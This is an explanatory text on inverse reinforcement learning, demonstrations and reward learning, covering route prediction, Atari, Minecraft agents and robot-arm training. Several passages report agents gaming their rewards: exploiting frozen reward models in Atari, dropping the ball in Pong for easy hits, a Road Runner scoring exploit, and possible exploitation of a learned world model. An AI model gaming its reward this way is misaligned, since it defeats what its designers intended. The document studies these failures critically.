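Suppose a driver can take a 10-minute route or a 14-minute route and chooses the shorter one on 80 trips out of 100. The ratio of the probabilities is 4, so the rewards must differ by ln 4 ≈ 1.39. If time is the only feature, each extra minute lowers the reward by about 0.35. The model then predicts a 97 per cent chance that the driver will choose the shorter of two other routes that differ by 10 minutes.

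Training finds this weight by comparing feature counts. The driver's trips last 10.8 minutes on average. With a weight of zero, the model assigns both routes equal probability, which gives an average of 12 minutes. Because the driver's average is lower, training lowers the reward for each minute until the model's average matches it.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They described roads and turns with 22 features, trained on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the rest from their start and end points. The predicted routes shared 78.8 per cent of their distance with the real ones. Predicting the fastest route gave 72.4 per cent, and the best competing inverse method gave 77.7 per cent. The gain over the other inverse methods was statistically significant but small.

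The formula allows for random mistakes, as long as serious ones are rare. But if a driver takes a longer route every day because she has never heard of the shorter one, the model would wrongly infer that she prefers the longer route.

### Many rewards, one behaviour

In the room with squares A, B and C, a person walks forward to the door. A reward of zero everywhere explains this, because every policy is then equally good. Maximum-entropy learning rules out this explanation for people with clear preferences, since zero reward would make all routes equally likely, but other ambiguities remain.

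In reward shaping, a method that Ng and others analysed in 1999, a designer assigns a number Φ to every state and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step. If Φ is 0 in A, 2 in B, 4 in C and 0 beyond the door, and γ = 0.9, the rewards for walking forward change from 0, 0 and 10 to 1.8, 1.6 and 6. The return from A is 1.8 + 0.9 × 1.6 + 0.81 × 6 = 8.1, the same as before.

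The additions cancel along any route because the robot loses on leaving a square what it gained on entering it, after accounting for discounting. Every policy's return from a given starting state therefore changes by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. Unlike the bonus for entering C in the earlier example, shaping gives the robot no reason to go back and forth.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), count how much freedom remains in the reward if the person chooses better actions more often, in a precisely known way. The room has three squares and three actions, so the reward consists of nine numbers. The probabilities of the three actions in each square must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only two independent numbers per square, six in all. That leaves three numbers free, and observing the person for longer in the same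 room will not determine them.

Some of this freedom is harmless, since a shaped reward leads to the same best behaviour as the original even if the door moves. The earlier alternative, "reach the right-hand end", leads to different behaviour once the door moves. The same problem arises with trained agents when several goals fit one training set.

### Goals and errors

All these methods assume that the demonstrator is at least roughly good at getting what they want. Mindermann and Armstrong drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They describe a person by a reward and a planner, where the planner is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both from it.

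Suppose a person in square A always walks forward and never waits. Each of these pairs predicts exactly that:

| Planner | Reward for going forward | Reward for waiting | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Forward |
| Anti-rational: picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Forward |
| Fixed habit: ignores rewards | 0 | 0 | Forward |

A robot designed to assist people would help the rational person to the door, hold the anti-rational person back, and have no reason to do anything for the person with the habit. More observation cannot show which person the robot is dealing with, because the pairs all predict the same actions.

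Mindermann and Armstrong measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The rational explanation is not much simpler than the others in the table by this measure. Running the planner on the reward reproduces the behaviour, so no pair that explains the behaviour can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself. All three pairs come close to this minimum. A few lines of code added to a description of the behaviour are enough to produce a planner that always returns it, or a reward of 1 for whatever the person does.

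A realistic account of a person would include what they want and where they go wrong. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that such an account is longer than the pairs in the table, so a preference for simplicity counts against it. Reversing both the reward and the planner gives an exactly opposite account that is only a few symbols longer. Simplicity therefore gives almost no reason to prefer a person's goals to the reverse.

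The argument depends on the programming language, because someone could design a language in which the realistic account is the shortest program. The paper assumes a "reasonable" language, in which operations such as changing a sign take little code, but it does not strictly define how little. This seems a modest assumption. The more important limit is that the argument covers only what can be inferred from behaviour and a preference for simplicity. People often agree about when someone has made a mistake, which Mindermann and Armstrong take as a sign that people share further assumptions about one another. An engineer can give a machine such assumptions, although the machine could not have derived them from behaviour alone.

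Oku's helicopter drifted during flips, and the recordings alone could not show whether he intended the drift. The researchers treated slow drift as an error and added the advice that a flip should stay in place.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the paper, compares the problem to two physical theories that make identical predictions. A physicist can use either theory equally well, but the choice between two sets of preferences matters more because an assistant acts on them.

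### Possible remedies and their limits

Researchers can build in a specific model of human error. Mindermann and Armstrong cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues that infers a person's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning. This helps if the person has the bias in the model, but psychologists have described many biases. Researchers can also learn how people plan from tasks where the goal is known, assuming that people plan the same way when the goal is unknown.

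Cao and colleagues prove that observing people in two sufficiently different environments, or observing two people who share a reward but discount the future differently, can determine the reward up to an added constant. The proof assumes that people choose well apart from a known kind of randomness. An anti-rational planner with a reversed reward behaves just like its rational counterpart in every environment, so observing more environments can't distinguish the two.

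Bayesian methods assign a probability to each candidate reward instead of settling on one. Suppose a robot starts with equal probabilities for "reach the door" and "reach the right-hand end". While the door is on the right, demonstrations don't change these probabilities. Then someone moves the door to the left, and the person walks left. If that walk has a probability of 0.9 under the first reward and 0.1 under the second, the probability of "reach the door" rises to 90 per cent, and a second such walk raises it to nearly 99. Until then, the equal probabilities show that the robot is uncertain, so it can ask. But if two rewards predict the same behaviour everywhere, no demonstration changes their relative odds, which depend on the designer's initial assumptions.

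A designer can also test a learned reward. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) look for a small set of questions or situations that reveals whether an agent's values match a person's. A good question for the robot would be where it would go if the door were on the left. They prove that in some settings a fixed number of questions is enough to cover an unlimited range of environments. Their exact results assume a rational agent, so passing is weaker evidence about a neural network that pursues its reward imperfectly.

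### Demonstrations meant to teach

So far the demonstrator has simply done the task. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016) treats the person and the robot as players in a game. Both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. In this game, the best demonstration may differ from the best way to do the task.

In a hypothetical example, a gardener has ten minutes to show a robot how to clear a garden. Clearing dry leaves is worth 10 points a minute, wet leaves 8 and twigs nothing. A gardener who focuses on doing the job rather than teaching spends all ten minutes on dry leaves and earns 100 points. The robot then has to work for 100 minutes in a corner that contains only wet leaves and twigs. The demonstration included neither, so if the robot picks one at random, it will earn 400 points on average. If the gardener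 had spent one of the ten minutes on wet leaves, the demonstration would have earned 98 points and the robot 800.

The robot has to know that the gardener is teaching. If it assumes it is watching an expert at work, it may interpret the minute on wet leaves as a mistake. Cooperation also does not solve Mindermann and Armstrong's problem, because the robot still needs a model of how the gardener's actions depend on what the gardener wants.

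Oku did some teaching of this sort. During the 20 minutes of general flying, he made sudden, isolated movements of each control stick that weren't part of any stunt. These movements showed how the helicopter responded, so the researchers needed less data.

### Inferring the reward of a language model

Inverse reinforcement learning can also help to find out what a trained system pursues. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text. Developers often train such a model on reward while penalising its KL divergence from a base policy. If the penalty has strength β and training reaches the best possible policy, the result resembles the maximum-entropy formula:

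P(answer) = base probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

An observer who knows both sets of probabilities can then calculate how much more reward one answer earned than another. If β = 0.1 and training made one answer to a question four times as likely as before and another half as likely, the first must have earned 0.1 × ln 8 ≈ 0.21 more reward than the second. Real training stops short of the best policy, so this is only an estimate.

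In *Insights from the Inverse* (2025), Joselowitz and colleagues applied inverse reinforcement learning to language models that had been trained to produce less toxic text. Their best inferred rewards predicted human preferences with over 80 per cent accuracy. New models trained on the inferred rewards did about as well as the originals on toxicity tests, or better. They also found that different rewards could explain the same model, as the theory predicts.

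*The Alignment Auditor* (2025), by Bou and colleagues, addresses this ambiguity with a Bayesian method that infers a range of possible rewards, narrows the range as evidence accumulates, and flags prompts on which the inferred reward is too uncertain to trust. The researchers in these studies could check the inferred rewards because they knew what the models' training had rewarded. An auditor who suspects that a model has picked up an unintended goal has no known reward to compare against, and a reward that fits the model's ordinary answers may fail on the rare prompts where that goal would change them.

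## Two video games where rewards are rare

When a video game keeps score, the score can serve as the reward, so nobody has to infer one. But an agent can learn from the score only if it sometimes earns points, and in some games it almost never does.

The Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* is the best-known example. The player moves through a series of chambers, collecting keys and diamonds and avoiding traps. To reach the key in the first room, the player must go down a ladder, a rope and a second ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder. None of these moves earns points. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) reports that an agent acting at random earns a reward about once in half a million steps. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded actions more likely, so it can do very little before the agent earns its first reward.

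An Atari agent chooses among 18 actions. Suppose a reward requires ten correct actions in a row, with only one correct action at each step. There are 18¹⁰, or about 3.6 trillion, possible sequences, and an agent that guesses at random needs that many tries on average.

Now suppose the agent has a recording of one successful run and can start from any point in it. It starts just before the last choice, where random guessing finds the right action after 18 tries on average. It then starts one choice earlier, needs another 18 tries, and already knows what to do next. All ten choices take about 180 tries. Each further choice adds only 18 tries, whereas without the recording it multiplies the total by 18. The example assumes that the agent remembers an action after one success. Real agents do not, but the example still illustrates the difference in growth.

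### Keeping demonstrations in the training data

Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, used recordings in a different way. Their method, DQfD, trains a network to estimate Q(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s. The network first trains on the demonstrations alone, for 750,000 updates, and only then starts to play. Training lowers a sum of four terms:

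Loss = one-step loss + λ₁ × ten-step loss + λ₂ × margin loss + λ₃ × weight penalty

The numbers λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ set the weight of each term. Hester and colleagues set λ₁ and λ₂ to 1 and λ₃ to 0.00001.

The one-step loss is the squared difference between Q(s, a) and r + γQ(s′, a′). Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action the network currently rates highest in s′. An older copy of the network computes the value of a′, which reduces overestimation. This loss makes each estimate consistent with the one that follows it.

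The ten-step loss does the same over a longer stretch. It adds the next ten discounted rewards to the estimated value of the state after them. A reward in the recording therefore affects the estimates for much earlier states sooner in training.

The margin loss makes the network prefer the demonstrator's action:

Margin loss = max over a of [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, demonstrator's action)

The margin m(a) is 0 for the demonstrator's action and 0.8 for every other action. Suppose the network gives the demonstrator's action a value of 5.0 and two other actions values of 4.9 and 3.0. With the margins added, the three values are 5.0, 5.7 and 3.8, so the loss is 5.7 − 5.0 = 0.7. The loss falls to zero once the value of every other action is at least 0.8 below that of the demonstrator's action.

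The network needs the margin loss because a demonstration contains no information about the actions the person did not take. In the room with squares A, B and C, the person always goes forward from B, so the recordings contain no evidence about going back. The untrained network might happen to assign going back a value of 20. The one-step loss would then pull the value of going forward from A towards 0.9 × 20 = 18 instead of the true value of 8.1, and in a longer room the error would spread to earlier squares. With the margin loss, going back from B has to be worth at least 0.8 less than going forward, so the value of B depends on the action the person demonstrated.

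The margin loss would not be enough by itself because it only ranks the actions within each state, and reinforcement learning also needs values that are consistent from one state to the next. The last term, the weight penalty, keeps the weights small so that the network is less likely to memorise the few recordings it has.

Once the agent starts playing, it adds its own experience to the memory that holds the demonstrations, and training draws examples from both. New experience eventually replaces old, but the demonstrations stay permanently. Training draws more often on examples that the network predicts badly, and it applies the margin loss only to the demonstrations.

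Hester and colleagues tested DQfD on 42 Atari games, using 3 to 12 human runs of each. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the five human runs scored between 32,300 and 34,900. DQfD averaged 4,638 over its best stretch of training, a similar agent without demonstrations averaged 0.1, and a policy that only copied the person averaged 576. DQfD therefore did far better than learning from reward alone or copying alone, but far worse than the person. These scores are no longer current, but the comparison between the three agents is still informative.

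Over the first million steps, DQfD outscored the agent without demonstrations in 41 of the 42 games. That agent needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. The head start did not always lead to a better final policy. In *Video Pinball*, DQfD averaged about 19,000 points and the agent without demonstrations about 101,000.

The demonstrations also did not keep the agent close to human play. In *Road Runner*, agents typically learn to exploit the scoring in a way that looks very different from how people play. The best human run scored 20,200. DQfD averaged about 50,200, close to the 51,700 of the agent without demonstrations, so DQfD had probably found the same exploit.

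### Learning backwards from one recording

Salimans and Chen came closer to the arithmetic with the ten choices. They recorded a single run of *Montezuma's Revenge*, about 15 minutes long, with a tool that let them reverse time and correct their mistakes. It scored 71,500. Their agent never trained to copy the actions in it. Instead, it used ordinary reinforcement learning on the game score but started from saved states in the recording:

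1. The agent starts near the end of the recording and plays on.
2. If at least 20 per cent of its attempts match or beat the recorded score from that point onwards, the starting point moves a little earlier.
3. This repeats until the agent starts at the beginning of the game.

Early in training, the agent might start right in front of the key, where a single jump earns the reward. Later it starts halfway up the ladder to the key, then in front of the skull, then on the rope.

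Earlier starting points make each attempt longer. In the example with ten choices, 18 tries at each of the ten stages come to 18 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 990 choices if every try runs to the end. The total grows roughly with the square of the number of choices in the sequence. Salimans and Chen confirmed this pattern in a toy problem where one wrong step sends the agent off a cliff. Training time grew with the square of the cliff's length when the agent used the demonstration, and exponentially when it always started from the beginning.

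In *Montezuma's Revenge* the agent scored 74,500, the highest published result at the time. It collected more diamonds than Salimans and Chen had collected, and it used a key that reappears after a while, which they had not known about. Training took 50 billion frames and two weeks on 128 graphics processors. Salimans and Chen had the resources for only one such run, so they could not tell how reliably the method works.

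The agent was also fragile. When the researchers made the game repeat the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, its average score dropped to about 10,000. With a random action 1 per cent of the time, it averaged 8,400. It coped well with a short random delay at the start, so it had not just memorised a list of button presses. But much of its score depended on staying close to a practised route. The researchers observed informally that human players also did worse under such disturbances, though less so.

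The method failed on two other Atari games, *Gravitar* and *Pitfall*. It also requires software that can restore any saved moment, which no physical machine can do. The recording helps the agent find rewards, but because it determines only where the agent starts, nothing in the training discourages actions that the person would have avoided.

### When the agent has to learn the reward too

Atari games come with a score, but many tasks do not. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, hid the score from their agents and replaced it with a reward model, a network that learned from comparisons. An annotator watched two clips of the agent's play, each about 1.7 seconds long, and chose the better one. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the model assigns to the two clips, it predicts

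P(annotator prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

With totals of 2 and 1, the predicted probability is 73 per cent. Training adjusts the rewards until the predictions fit the annotator's choices. The formula has the same form as the one for a driver's choice between routes.

The agent first learned from demonstrations with a version of DQfD. It then alternated between playing for the model's reward and supplying new clips for comparison, up to 6,800 pairs in all. In most experiments the annotator was a program that compared clips by the game's true score, which made it possible to run many tests. In others, human contractors compared the clips.

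Demonstrations helped most in games where rewards were rare. With comparisons alone, agents made no progress in *Montezuma's Revenge* or *Private Eye*, which both require a lot of exploration. An agent that never leaves the first room produces clips that are all about equally bad, so comparing them teaches it little. Overall, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

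Poor demonstrations could hurt performance. In the racing game *Enduro*, agents did better without demonstrations because the demonstrator was a weak player. In some experiments, the researchers also added automatic comparisons that always ranked a clip of the demonstrator above a clip of the early agent. These comparisons helped in the games that require exploration but hurt in *Breakout*, where the demonstrator had not dug tunnels behind the wall.

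The researchers then took the reward model from a successful run, froze it, and trained a new agent on it. In *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, the new agents did much worse than the originals, even though the reward model had already finished learning. They found behaviour that the model rated highly but that earned few points, so the predicted reward rose while the true score fell sharply. This reward hacking arose because the model had learned only from clips of earlier agents and could be badly wrong about behaviour those agents had never shown.

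In the full method, such behaviour appears in the next batch of clips, the annotator rates it lower, and the model changes. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only with frozen models, and concluded that continued feedback is effective against it in Atari games. The evidence is weaker for human annotators because most of the feedback came from a program with access to the true score, whereas a person can correct a loophole only if it looks wrong in a clip of less than two seconds.

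The human comparisons also introduced faults. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, people marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score does not penalise death, and the agent became passive. They also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be heading somewhere promising, which trapped it in repetitive, fruitless movements. Unlike the reward shaping described earlier, people's informal encouragement comes with no guarantee against such traps. In *Pong* and *Breakout*, people favoured hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent could earn more reward by dropping the ball and taking an easy hit after the restart. More feedback of the same kind would not have corrected this.

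### Learning Minecraft from online videos

*Minecraft* takes place in a randomly generated world made of blocks. To get a diamond, a player has to chop logs, saw them into planks, build a crafting table, make a wooden and then a stone pickaxe, smelt iron in a furnace, make an iron pickaxe and dig deep underground. Random exploration is unlikely to complete even the first step, because chopping one log with the normal mouse and keyboard controls takes 60 attack actions in a row. If a random policy attacks half the time, its chance of doing this is 1 in 2⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion.

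Plenty of people have posted videos of themselves playing *Minecraft*, but the videos do not record which keys they pressed. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, a project at OpenAI, found a way to recover this information:

1. Contractors played the game while software recorded their screens, keypresses and mouse movements.
2. The researchers used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers each action from the video before and after it.
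3. They collected about 270,000 hours of online video and used another network to remove unsuitable material, such as footage with the player's face in a corner. About 70,000 hours remained.
4. The inverse dynamics model labelled this video with actions, and a policy with half a billion adjustable numbers trained on the result by behavioural cloning.
5. For the hardest task, a smaller version of the policy trained further on videos of the first few minutes of a game, and then on reward.

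Inferring an action that has already happened is much easier than choosing the next one. If the view swings left, the player moved the mouse left. To predict the player's next action, a policy has to infer what the player is trying to do. The inverse dynamics model correctly identified 90.6 per cent of keypresses and needed about a hundredth as much data as a cloned policy would have. In a smaller test, policies trained on the model's labels played about as well when the model had learned from only 100 hours of recordings.

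The cloned policy learned to chop trees, swim, hunt animals, and to climb by repeatedly jumping and placing a block under itself. But it made only 0.19 crafting tables an hour, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. It had learned from people with many different goals, and no one could tell it which goal to pursue.

Baker and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train agents from several starting points to make a diamond pickaxe in ten-minute games. Each agent received a reward for every item on the way to the pickaxe, with larger rewards for later items. An agent that started from random weights never learned to collect logs reliably. One that started from the cloned policy learned to make furnaces but never smelted iron. The agent that had also trained on the videos of early play made an iron pickaxe in over 80 per cent of games, found diamonds in almost 20 per cent and made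 a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 per cent. Human players with the same goal and time limit did so in 57, 15 and 12 per cent of games respectively.

The agent matched or beat people on the first two items, but it had practiced for 14 billion frames. At 20 frames a second, that is almost 200,000 hours of play, more than twice the length of the filtered video.

This training also included a penalty on KL divergence from the cloned policy, which helped preserve the agent's existing abilities. The cloned policy had learned from videos of people using furnaces, so it probably had some tendency to smelt iron once it had the materials. But reward training begins with logs and planks, and the updates that improve those skills can erase others before the agent has been rewarded for them. An agent trained without the penalty learned to obtain logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, but got no further. Developers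 of language models also use this penalty for safety.

### Two other ways to reach diamonds

Finding diamonds in *Minecraft* turned out not to require demonstrations, just as Go programs later reached top strength without human games. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023; published in *Nature* in 2025) describes DreamerV3, the first algorithm to collect diamonds from scratch without human data.

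DreamerV3 learns a world model, a network that predicts the results of the agent's actions. The agent plays the real game to collect experience for the model, then practises on 16-step sequences that the model generates. A second network estimates the rewards beyond those 16 steps. The agent also receives a small bonus for varying its actions. DreamerV3 scales down large returns but leaves small ones unchanged, so that when rewards are rare, random fluctuations in tiny returns do not outweigh the bonus and the agent keeps exploring. The figure of 3.6 trillion sequences assumed blind guessing, so it does not apply to an agent that can predict the results of its actions.

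Success rates for DreamerV3 and VPT are hard to compare because Hafner and colleagues count the share of trained agents that ever find a diamond, while Baker and colleagues count the share of games in which one agent finds one. DreamerV3 shows that an agent can reach diamonds through exploration alone, but it has to play badly for a long time first, which is harmless in *Minecraft* but may be unacceptable on a physical robot.

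Dreamer 4 avoids this by learning only from recordings, without playing the real game before its test. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on the 2,541 hours of contractor play that the VPT project had released. A world model first learned to predict the video from the players' actions. The agent then learned to copy the players and to predict rewards, and finally practised inside the model by reinforcement learning.

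Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent of 60-minute games and found diamonds in 0.7 per cent. During the test, a fixed list of subtasks guided it towards the diamonds. A large model, trained first on general images and text and then to copy the same players, made an iron pickaxe in 11 per cent of games.

| | Human recordings for training | Practice in the real game | Length of each test game | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
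|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT after reinforcement learning | 1,962 labelled hours and about 70,000 hours of video | Almost 200,000 hours | 10 minutes | Over 80% | Almost 20% |
| Dreamer 4 | 2,541 labelled hours | None | 60 minutes | 29% | 0.7% |
| Human players | n/a | n/a | 10 minutes | 57% | 15% |

Hafner and colleagues report that Dreamer 4 greatly outperforms VPT with a hundredth of the data, but they compare it with a VPT policy trained only by imitation. The VPT agent that also practised in the real game did much better than Dreamer 4 in a sixth of the time.

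Practising inside a learned model carries a risk similar to that of frozen reward models. Dreamer 4's world model and its reward predictions stay fixed while the agent practises, so the agent could learn to exploit their mistakes. A person playing inside the world model could complete 14 of 16 tasks, but the model uses only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change without reason. The researchers penalised KL(new, base), with the copied policy as the base, to keep the agent's behaviour reasonable. The penalty probably also keeps the agent in situations like the recorded ones, where the model is most accurate. Practice in the model improved the agent's results in the real game, so exploitation can't have been severe.

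### Tasks without a score

DreamerV3 could learn to collect diamonds in Minecraft without demonstrations because a program can check whether a player has one. It is harder to write a program that checks whether a house suits its village. A designer could reward walls, a door and a roof, but an agent could earn all of those rewards by building an ugly box, or by tearing down a neighbour's house for materials. More exploration would not teach the agent that either was wrong, because neither would lower its reward.

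*The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021) set four *Minecraft* tasks, each with a short English description and human demonstrations but no reward function. People who had read the same description judged the results. In the 2022 competition, described in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (2023), the organisers turned these human judgements into a rating for each entry. Agents in BASALT need human feedback to learn both what the task is and how to do it. *BEDD* (2023), which presents a dataset for these tasks, points out that human feedback is not critical for identifying the task in most comparable tests.

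An experiment with VPT gives some idea of how much a policy can learn from recordings without a reward. Contractors had ten minutes to build a basic house, mainly from wood, sand and dirt. After further cloning on recordings of their play, the policy made 213 times as many crafting tables as before and produced its first wooden and stone tools. These counts measure building skills, not the quality of the houses, which a person would have to judge.

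The recordings also don't show everything the contractors wanted. For example, they don't show whether the contractors built in wood because they liked it or because ten minutes was too short for stone. Someone could settle that by comparing a wooden house with a stone one. Ibarz and colleagues added comparisons of this kind to demonstrations.

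## Robots that copy first and then practise

A robot arm can't practise for billions of frames as the *Minecraft* agents did, because it moves in real time and a person has to clean up after its mistakes. Robot developers therefore rely heavily on demonstrations and try to have the robot learn as much as possible from a few hundred practice runs.

The robotics company Physical Intelligence trained its model π∗0.6 this way (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025, *π∗0.6*). It is a vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. In the tests it controlled two arms with simple grippers, using three cameras and sending 50 commands a second. The model first learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations of many tasks on many kinds of robot. People typically give such demonstrations by controlling the arms remotely, which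 is called teleoperation.

According to Physical Intelligence's announcement of *π∗0.6* (2025), it is fairly easy to get a robot to succeed half the time by imitation alone, but very hard to get it to succeed every time. Even succeeding half the time depends on two techniques that made cloning work on robot arms.

### Left or right of the obstacle

Suppose people steer a gripper around a cup, half of them passing 20 centimetres to the left and half 20 centimetres to the right. A policy that outputs one number and trains on squared error does best by predicting the average, which is zero, and this drives the gripper straight into the cup. Its average squared error is 20² = 400, whereas always passing 20 centimetres to the right would give 800.

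A diffusion policy learns to generate actions like the demonstrated ones instead of averaging them. During training, software mixes each demonstrated action with random noise, and the network learns to estimate the original action from the mixture. In use, the policy starts from pure noise and corrects it in small steps. The first corrections point towards the middle, since either route is still possible. But a value slightly to the right halfway through probably came from a right-hand demonstration, so the later corrections push it further right. Different starting noise would have led to the left. π∗0.6 uses a closely related method called flow matching.

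A policy that chooses a new action 50 times a second could still go left at one moment and right at the next. To avoid this, designers usually have the policy predict a block of actions and carry out several of them before it uses new camera images. The policy can't respond to anything unexpected while it carries out these actions, which can take up to a second.

### Why long blocks help

The usual explanation for the success of long blocks is that they reduce compounding error, because a policy that makes fewer decisions has fewer chances to drift away from the demonstrations. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, August 2026) tested this against another explanation, that people act partly from memory while most robot policies receive only the last one or two camera frames.

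For example, a person lining up a table leg may pause before screwing it in. A policy that receives two frames from the middle of the pause has no information about how long the pause has lasted, so it may keep waiting or lining up the leg indefinitely. Executing a long block of actions moves the robot past the pause.

Zeng and colleagues trained diffusion policies to predict 15 actions from two frames, and varied how many of the 15 the robot carried out before looking again. With human demonstrations, an intermediate number worked best in all four simulated tasks. They then replaced the human demonstrator with a program whose actions depended only on information the policy also had, and the robot did best when it looked again after every action. When they added hidden pauses and repeated alignments to the program in the table-leg task, an intermediate number was best again.

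The researchers also ran three rounds of a form of DAgger in which the expert takes over when a run goes wrong, with 40 corrections per round. If long blocks mainly prevented compounding error, this training should have helped short blocks most. The best block length did not noticeably change for the policy that had learned from the program with hidden pauses, and it became slightly shorter for the other policy. The corrections fixed missed insertions but not the endless lining up, because they contained the same hidden pauses as the original demonstrations.

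Compounding error did matter when data were scarce. With only 100 demonstrations, even the policy that learned from the program without hidden pauses did best with four actions at a time. The DAgger test also covered only one simulated task. Earlier work by Zhang and others found an advantage for long blocks even when the expert had no hidden memory. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this result but suspect that a small training set or an unreliable expert explains it.

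A policy that receives a longer history can do without long blocks of actions. With 1,000 demonstrations from the program with pauses, policies that received 12 to 20 frames succeeded in 93.2 per cent of runs while carrying out at most three actions at a time. The best two-frame policy carried out six at a time and succeeded in 90.6 per cent. The gain in success is small, but a robot that carries out fewer actions before looking again can also stop sooner. Designers have mostly kept histories short because of causal confusion, the problem seen in the car that learned to brake when its brake light was on.

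### Learning from good and bad runs

None of this teaches a robot to avoid its own mistakes. If it copied its practice runs, it would learn to repeat the mistakes in them. It has to find out which actions were good, but a failure may appear long after the action that caused it. In Physical Intelligence's example, a robot grips the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the ground coffee, at a bad angle. Nothing goes wrong until it tries to lock the portafilter into the espresso machine.

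The company's method, RECAP, works as follows:

1. The robot attempts the task. In some runs, a person watches and takes over by teleoperation when it makes a mistake. People then mark each run as a success or a failure.
2. A second network learns to predict the value of each moment in a run. Every step costs 1 point and a failure costs a large additional penalty, so in a run that will succeed the value is minus the number of steps remaining.
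3. The change in this value gives each action an advantage, which measures how much better things went than expected.
4. Actions whose advantage is above a threshold get the label "positive", and the rest get "negative". Human corrections always get "positive".
5. The policy trains by imitation on all the data, good and bad, with the label as an extra input. When the robot later does the task, the label is always "positive".

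Steps 1 to 5 can then repeat. The formula for the advantage is

A = rewards over the next 50 steps + V(50 steps later) − V(now).

Suppose a robot folding a shirt is 600 steps from finishing, so V is −600. If V is −500 after 50 more steps, the advantage is −50 − 500 + 600 = 50, because the robot has made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps. If it crumples the shirt instead and V falls to −700 over those 50 steps, the advantage is −150. In the coffee example, V should fall at the bad grip if the network has learned from other runs that such grips end badly.

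The threshold determines how selective the training is. Amin and colleagues usually set it so that about 40 per cent of the data from the robot's own runs counted as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts they lowered the share to 10 per cent, because the robot already succeeded nearly every time and they wanted it to work faster.

Asking for positive actions changes the policy's probabilities according to this formula:

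new probability ∝ p(action) × [p(action | positive) / p(action)]^β

Suppose two grips are equally common in the data, but the first makes up 80 per cent of the positive examples. With β = 1, the robot chooses the first grip 80 per cent of the time. With β = 2, the two weights are 0.5 × 1.6² = 1.28 and 0.5 × 0.4² = 0.08, so it chooses the first grip 94 per cent of the time. An action that never occurs in the data keeps a probability of zero, so practice mostly changes how often the robot does things that people or earlier versions of the policy have already done.

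### What practice achieved

Amin and colleagues tested the method on four tasks. Their baseline was the same model after training on demonstrations of the task but before any practice. It had already learned to use the positive and negative labels during its general training, so the gains in the table are not measured against pure cloning.

| Task | Time limit | Practice runs | Change in successes per hour | Success rate after practice |
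|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts | 200 seconds | 300 in each of two rounds, without corrections | Up about 50% | Over 90% |
| Fold a button-up shirt | 500 seconds | 450 without and 287 with corrections, on all kinds of laundry | More than doubled | Below 90% |
| Make a double espresso | 200 seconds | 414 without and 429 with corrections | More than doubled | Over 90% |
| Assemble and stack a box | 600 seconds | 600 without and 360 with corrections in each of two rounds | Fell at first, then about doubled | About 90% |

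Failures roughly halved on the shirt and espresso tasks. In a stricter test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position from which the baseline often failed. After two rounds of 600 runs, it succeeded 97 per cent of the time. Amin and colleagues attribute this to practice without human corrections, but their appendix lists 658 runs with corrections for the same test, so it is unclear how much the robot learned by itself.

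The conference version of the paper (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026) adds a comparison that helps to separate the two. On the T-shirt task, a policy trained only on demonstrations and corrections did worse than one that also learned from its own runs.

All these figures are the company's own. The reports also differ on how long the robot made espresso in one demonstration. The paper gives 13 hours, while the company's web page gives 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m., which is 18 hours.

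### Tests by other researchers

Outside tests have so far examined adapted versions of RECAP. *RePO-VLA* (2026) used an open-source reproduction because the official code and trained models were not available. It compared the reproduction's learning step with its own method on a fixed set of data. The two methods had learned from different kinds of runs, so the paper concluded that neither result showed one method to be better.

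*SimPT* (2026) identifies a weakness in the labels. The value network scores the same runs it was trained on, so it may have partly memorised how each one ended. If it had memorised every ending, it would predict failure from the first step of a failed run, and its value would not drop at the mistake. Refining the labels to counter this raised the success rate across seven simulated tasks from 76.5 to 79.4 per cent, with 1,400 runs per version. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain is 0.4 to 5.4 percentage points, so the improvement is probably real but could be tiny.

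Researchers can rarely run so many trials on real robots. *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026) tested reduced versions of RECAP on an arm that moves chess pieces, with 25 real trials per model. A robot that succeeded in 20 of 25 trials could have a true success rate from about 60 to 90 per cent.

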